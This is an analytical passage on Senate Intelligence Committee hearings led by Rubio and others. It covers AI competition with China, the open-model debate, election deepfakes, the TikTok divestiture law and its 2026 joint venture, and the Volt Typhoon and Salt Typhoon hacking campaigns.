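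Some of these figures are better evidence than others. Cloud computing use measures adoption directly, and firms often run AI in the cloud. A conference paper shows that a university does research, which is closer to invention than to training the ordinary engineers Ding considered essential. Most of the data also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Ding acknowledged exceptions such as mobile payments, which China adopted very quickly.

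He also criticized the committee's own 2022 report on counterintelligence, which Rubio had promoted, for using "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times and never mentioning diffusion or adoption. This is a fair objection to Rubio's emphasis on theft, because a stolen design adds little to China's economy if few companies can use it.

Ding's argument is less effective against Rubio's worry about war. Ding wrote that his findings had less bearing on military power, and a government can supply AI to its military without spreading it to thousands of small businesses. But he rejected the claim that American regulation would let China race ahead. He expected the American lead to last, and thought China was years behind in large language models, the systems that power chatbots, partly because of censorship and a shortage of advanced chips.

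### The dispute over open models

Much of the rest of the hearing was about whether American companies should release open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone, including a foreign army, can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

LeCun (2023) argued in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* that open AI models would help the United States stay ahead. He said outside researchers would find flaws, businesses would build products on a shared foundation, and Americans would improve the models faster than rivals could adopt them. He accepted that some models should stay private. He told the senators that Meta had spent thousands of hours trying to make Llama 2 misbehave before releasing it, and that open language models had so far not caused the harm people feared.

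Warner was unconvinced. Talk of "democratizing" AI reminded him of the early social media companies, which had promised to deal with the harms later. He wanted to know what would stop Chinese intelligence from using whatever Americans released. Ding favored openness for basic infrastructure, such as the rules that let computers find each other on the internet, but was less sure about powerful models. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's weights private and let developers use the model through an interface, which allowed it to block users in China.

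Warner conceded to LeCun's side that users had quickly got around ChatGPT's safeguards, and that an open model would at least let more people look for such weaknesses. Rubio took no part in this dispute, but it bore directly on his concern about technology that crosses borders, because an American company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to decide who uses them.

### Fake videos and elections

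In 2024 Rubio turned to political deception made with AI. At a hearing on 15 May he imagined a convincing fake video of a Senate candidate appearing 72 hours before the vote, and asked who would tell the public that it was false. He said everyone knows that the National Hurricane Center will issue the warning for a hurricane, but he did not know who was in charge of doing so for a deepfake.

Rubio based part of his questioning on a CNN report about a government exercise (transcript in Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections*, 2025). In the exercise, China released a fake video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. Officials could establish that the video was fake, but according to the report none volunteered to announce it, for fear that people would accuse the government of interfering in the election.

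Haines had already described a real case to the committee. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, someone released a fake recording of a candidate discussing how to rig the vote. Slovak law restricts campaigning and media comment in the final 48 hours, so news organizations struggled to expose the fake. The candidate narrowly lost. The case shows why Rubio was right to want a procedure in place beforehand, though it does not prove that the recording decided the election. Haines said that the agencies had experts who could authenticate suspicious media and a system for notifying the targets of foreign operations. Warner recalled that in 2020 several agencies had appeared together to expose Iranian emails, which made the warning harder to dismiss as partisan.

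Haines said China was using generative AI in its influence work, but the agencies had no sign that it would do more in the 2024 presidential race than in 2020, when it had not tried to change the result. She called Russia the most active threat, and Rubio said the Russians were "the best at it".

At another hearing, on 18 September 2024, Rubio recalled that he had warned about AI-generated videos in 2018 or 2019. The technology executives who testified had seen less damage than he had feared. Kent Walker of Google said AI had not yet brought a "sea change" in foreign attacks, and Nick Clegg of Meta said it had not stopped his company from disrupting those attacks, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024* (2025).

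Rubio agreed that companies should remove pure fabrications, such as imitation news sites, but he objected to treating an American's genuine opinion as disinformation just because Russian accounts had repeated it. He cited people who had doubted American involvement in Ukraine or suspected that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In March 2023 he had complained that closed societies exploit American openness, yet he did not want the United States to become less open in response. He evidently thought free speech was worth a disadvantage against adversaries that do not accept the same limits. He had left that kind of judgment unresolved when he asked his "AI general" question.

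### New laws and China's position in late 2026

The committee's legislation dealt with narrower problems than its hearings did. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 required the Director of National Intelligence to set policies for evaluating the AI models that the agencies buy or build. The act for fiscal year 2025 directed the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, to establish an AI security center to develop guidance on defending AI systems against attack. Neither act settled how far the United States should limit AI in war.

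Since then China has come closer to the United States than Ding expected. In late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the best Chinese ones were only months behind. China, which LeCun had hoped to outpace through openness, also produced the best open models. The quality of these models does not show how widely Chinese businesses use AI, so Ding's argument about diffusion could still be correct.

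American officials attribute part of China's progress to copying. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training another model on them (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so the private access that Ding preferred in 2023 offers only partial protection.

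The accusation resembles Rubio's complaints about stolen research, but the legal position is less clear. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If those two people are right, blocking distillation would slow Chinese companies without restoring the lead that Ding described.

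## TikTok and Chinese hacking, 2023–2025

TikTok, a short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had about 170 million American users by 2024. Rubio argued that the app gave Beijing a way to watch and influence Americans. In 2024 he also warned about Chinese hackers who had broken into American power, water and telephone companies.

### Three questions for the FBI director

At the worldwide threats hearing on 8 March 2023, Rubio asked FBI Director Christopher Wray what China's government could do through TikTok if ByteDance cooperated or had no choice. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence transcript, he asked whether Beijing could control data on millions of users, control the software on millions of devices, and spread divisive stories, for example by showing Americans videos that say Taiwan belongs to China and the United States should not resist an invasion.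 Wray answered yes to all three questions and added that the FBI might not see many outward signs of a campaign to spread such stories.

These answers concern what China could do, not what it had done, and Wray did not explain how TikTok could control a device. A phone's operating system normally limits an app to its own files and whatever else the user allows, such as the camera. To take over the phone, ByteDance would probably have to release an update that exploited a flaw in the operating system. Any popular app poses some risk of this kind, but Rubio worried that a hostile government could order ByteDance to release such an update.

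Rubio then said the Chinese version of TikTok encouraged children to study math and science, while American children had died copying videos about choking themselves. Wray called this one of many "telling indicators". But the difference does not prove a plan to harm Americans, because China's government closely regulates what apps show there, while American law leaves most of those choices to companies.

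When Rubio asked agency heads whether TikTok was bad for the country, none disagreed. He objected to what he described as the commerce secretary's suggestion that the government might hold back from banning the app because a ban would upset people under 35. Warner agreed that the app was a security threat and noted that Canada, the European Union and India had also taken action against it.

### The algorithm argument

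Rubio made a more precise case on 11 March 2024, in the hearing published as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025). "The problem is not TikTok or the videos," he said. He argued that TikTok's appeal came from one of the world's best AI algorithms, which needed Americans' data to predict what they wanted to watch. ByteDance owned the algorithm, so it had to have access to the data, wherever TikTok stored it, and Chinese law required ByteDance to obey the CCP. Rubio concluded that the party could demand a copy of the data, or order ByteDance to promote videos that would hurt an American candidate or turn Americans against each other.

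A recommendation algorithm learns by making predictions and correcting them. Suppose a user watches a cooking video to the end, replays it, and then skips a football clip. The system now rates her as more likely to watch similar cooking videos and less likely to watch football. It also compares her with people who have behaved like her, and may show her a gardening video because many of them enjoyed one. She doesn't have to state her interests, and the system may detect some she hasn't noticed.

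Rubio was therefore right that the algorithm needs data about its users, but he went too far in saying it could work only if the company in China had access to that data. An American company could run a copy of the software on its own computers and train it there. ByteDance would need access only if its engineers in China continued to run or improve the system. Wray nevertheless accepted Rubio's account and said the key point was that ByteDance was "beholden to the CCP".

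The legal part of the argument is stronger. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work, and a Chinese company would have little chance of beating the Communist Party in court. When Rubio asked whether ByteDance would have to hand over data or change its recommendations, Wray answered, "That's my understanding."

There is much less public evidence of actual abuse. ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees had improperly obtained TikTok data on American journalists while looking for the source of leaks. This showed that its staff could misuse the data, but not that Beijing had told them to. When TikTok later went to court, the US government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made the company manipulate what Americans saw.

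Wray told Rubio that such manipulation would be extremely hard to detect. This is plausible because every user sees a different selection of videos, and a small change in the rankings can look like an ordinary business decision. The difficulty of detection also makes the accusation hard to disprove. Rubio's case is therefore best understood as an argument for removing a dangerous power before China uses it. Congress had to decide whether that justified restricting a service that millions of Americans enjoyed.

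TikTok denied giving Americans' data to the Chinese government and said it would refuse any request for it. The company had spent years negotiating safeguards with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel that reviews such investments for security risks. In a letter reported by Fortune (2024), TikTok accused the Biden administration of "political demagoguery" during those talks.

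### The law and the free-speech objection

Rubio had introduced his own bill in December 2022. It would have blocked U.S. business by social media companies under the influence of China, Russia and several other adversaries, and it named TikTok and ByteDance. He and Angus King reintroduced it in 2023, but it did not pass.

In April 2024 Congress instead passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. This was in line with Wray's testimony at the March hearing, where he agreed with King that the problem would be much smaller if an American, Belgian or British company owned TikTok. Rubio welcomed the TikTok provision but voted against the foreign aid package that contained it.

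TikTok and some of its users sued under the First Amendment. Americans have a right to hear foreign propaganda, and a video saying that Taiwan belongs to China is lawful. Rubio defended Americans' right to share opinions that Russia also promoted. That is consistent with his support for a ban if he objected to a foreign government secretly selecting the videos, not to the opinions in them. But a ban would also silence people whose videos had nothing to do with China.

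The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. It relied on the risk that China could obtain data on TikTok's American users, and did not decide whether the fear of manipulated content would have been enough on its own to justify the law. The ruling therefore supports Rubio's concern about data more directly than his concern about propaganda.

Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* raises the objection that restricting one app does little to keep Americans' data from foreign governments. Other companies collect similar information, and some sell it. Wyden told the March 2024 hearing that he and Rubio had introduced a bill to stop foreign countries from buying Americans' data, which would partly address this objection.

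### TikTok's new owners

President Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in his first term, repeatedly delayed enforcement of the law after he returned to office. ByteDance completed a deal on 22 January 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, that put the American business into a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Legis1 gives the ownership as follows:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle, an American software company | 15% |
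| Silver Lake, an American investment firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Eight other private investors | 35% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

Oracle stores American users' data. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses a copy to the joint venture, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis summarized by Legis1. The joint venture promised to inspect the code and retrain the algorithm on American data. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) noted that the arrangement looked much like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

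The deal addresses Rubio's concern about ownership but has not been shown to address his main concern, control of the algorithm. The think tank FDD (2026), which favors a hard line on China, warned that ByteDance could still manipulate content through its control of the source code. FDD also thought the license might break the 2024 law, which bars the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on running a recommendation algorithm. Trump had declared that the deal complied with the law.

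In May, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the law, wrote to the joint venture's president to ask whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would keep supplying updates, and whether it would receive any data (Markey, 2026). The joint venture had not disclosed these details by then. If American staff now train and update their own copy, and ByteDance receives no data, the deal removes most of the danger that Rubio described. If ByteDance writes the updates, the joint venture has to find any hidden changes itself.

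That would be difficult. Markey cited a Justice Department official's court statement that TikTok's software had an estimated two billion lines of code, which Oracle expected to take three years to review. Even a complete review might not show whether a change was meant to keep people watching or to influence them. Markey also imagined ByteDance hiding a harmful change in an urgent security fix. The joint venture would then have to choose between installing the fix quickly and leaving users exposed while it checked the code.

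In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that federal employees could again have TikTok on government devices. In 2023 Rubio had cited the ban on such use as a sign of how serious the threat was. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) presented the reversal as further evidence that the original alarm had been a "moral panic". *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, made a similar argument. A political decision to relax a rule does not show that the risk was imaginary, nor did the original ban prove that China had misused the app.

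### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is American officials' name for a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into companies running essential services. The US government disclosed the campaign in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies and foreign partners warned that the hackers were preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks if a major conflict broke out, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2024). The hackers had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. MeriTalk reported that an FBI official listed the electrical grid, water treatment plants, oil and gas pipelines, and transport among their targets.

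The hackers used a method called "living off the land". They installed little software of their own and used tools already in the network, so their activity resembled that of an ordinary administrator. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in May 2024, the chair said this was partly why officials did not know how far the campaign had spread. Rob Joyce, who had previously led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, told the same hearing in *Joyce Written Statement* (2024) that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services, not to steal information.

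A hacker who has broken into a utility's office computers must also reach the systems that control the equipment to cut off the power, and operators may be able to run some of that equipment by hand. But even a short failure at a port or railway could delay American forces on their way to a war over Taiwan.

Rubio described this danger on 22 February 2024, two weeks after the agencies' warning, when an outage left tens of thousands of AT&T customers without mobile service. He wrote that he did not know the cause, but that a Chinese cyberattack on the eve of an invasion of Taiwan would be "100 times worse" and would hit "your power, your water and your bank", according to Fox News' *Rubio warns Chinese cyberattack 'will be 100 times worse' than AT&T outage*. Weitz explained for the Hudson Institute that the outage was an accident, apparently caused by a faulty procedure for expanding the network.

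Rubio's post did not mention Volt Typhoon. The official findings supported his concern about power and water, but the FBI official did not list banks. Rubio also wrote about "when" China would attack, while the agencies had warned only that China was preparing so that it could attack.

At the worldwide threats hearing less than three weeks later, Rubio stressed in his opening statement that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were increasingly working together to weaken the United States. Haines agreed that their cooperation was growing, but expected it to remain far short of a formal alliance. Rubio questioned Wray about migrants with gang ties and a smuggling network with links to the Islamic State, then turned to TikTok. He did not ask about hacking, and nobody named Volt Typhoon in the open session, though a closed one followed.

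Rubio's 2021 call for a public cyber-deterrence policy applies better to Volt Typhoon than to the SolarWinds breach, because Volt Typhoon was preparing to sabotage civilian services, which goes beyond ordinary espionage.

Beijing publicly denied responsibility, and a Chinese government cybersecurity center blamed a criminal ransomware group. Chinese officials reportedly acknowledged the attacks privately at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan. Fox News' *China linked to major US cyberattack during Biden’s term* attributes this account to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources. If the account is accurate, it supports Rubio's view of what the access was for.

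In June 2025 seven House Democrats led by Ritchie Torres of New York asked the Trump administration who was in charge of responding to China-backed cyberattacks. About 1,000 people had left the government's main cybersecurity agency that year, according to Axios' *Dems press Trump admin. for response to China-backed cyberattacks* (2025). In November the House voted 402 to 8 to pass a bill responding to Volt Typhoon. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, introduced a Senate version in May 2026.

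### Salt Typhoon

The hackers known as Salt Typhoon targeted telephone companies, apparently mainly for espionage. Their victims included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and officials eventually counted at least nine American companies. The hackers also got into the systems that carriers use for government wiretaps, which American law requires them to support. A foreign spy with access to those systems may learn whom the government is watching and warn his own agents.

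Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, said the breach allowed China to track millions of Americans' locations, record calls and read text messages, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. She said the targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. Her account does not specify how many calls or messages the hackers actually took.

In October 2024 Rubio called the Chinese hack of U.S. telecom companies "egregious, outrageous and dangerous", but would not say what the hackers had obtained, according to CBS News' *Sen. Marco Rubio says Chinese hacking of U.S. telecom companies*. He agreed with Warner that it might be one of the biggest breaches ever. After Trump chose him as secretary of state, he called it the "most disturbing and widespread incursion" into American telecommunications "in the history of the world". The Washington Examiner's *Senators ponder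 legislation to address Chinese intelligence hack* quotes his reason, the enormous size of the American telephone system, which shows how much was at risk but not how much China took.

China denied involvement in this campaign too. The breach showed a limit of the policy Rubio and Warner had pursued against Huawei. Chinese hackers got into AT&T's and Verizon's networks even though neither company had built its network with Huawei's equipment. Excluding a Chinese supplier removes one route into a network, but the operator still has to secure the others.

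In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, repealed the security rules it had adopted after the Salt Typhoon hack. Warner objected to the repeal (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Responds to FCC Rollback of Salt Typhoon Cybersecurity Rules*, 2025). A week earlier, he and Wyden had demanded that the administration release an unclassified report on weaknesses in American phone networks (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025).

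It was also unclear whether the hackers had left. In December 2025 Warner, by then the committee's vice chairman again, said he believed they were "still inside", although the agencies gave him conflicting assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). In February 2026 Cantwell asked the Senate Commerce Committee to call the heads of AT&T and Verizon to testify about whether their networks were secure.
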